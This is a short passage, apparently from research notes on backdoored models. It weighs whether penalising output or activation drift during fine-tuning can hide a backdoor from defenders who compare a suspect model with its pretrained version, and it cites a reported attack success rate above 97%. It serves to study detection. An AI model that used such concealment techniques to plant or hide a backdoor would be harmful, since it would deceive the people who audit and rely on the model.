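- Outputs on clean inputs would reveal less under logit anchoring, but an L2 penalty might not hide much here.
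- Activations on clean inputs could also look normal. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tried penalising changes in their classifier's internal activations on clean images, and the ASR stayed above 97%. A small difference on clean inputs therefore can't rule out a backdoor.

The penalty might also help defenders. If it suppresses changes that the backdoor doesn't need, a larger share of the remaining changes may belong to the backdoor, and the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained models might be easier to interpret. The studies here don't test this.

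A drift penalty cannot hide the backdoor on triggered inputs, because a working backdoor has to change the model's answers to them. A defender who ran the pretrained model and the suspect model on the same inputs would see them disagree as soon as the trigger appeared. Harmless fine-tuning also causes disagreements, so the defender would still have to work out which ones were suspicious.
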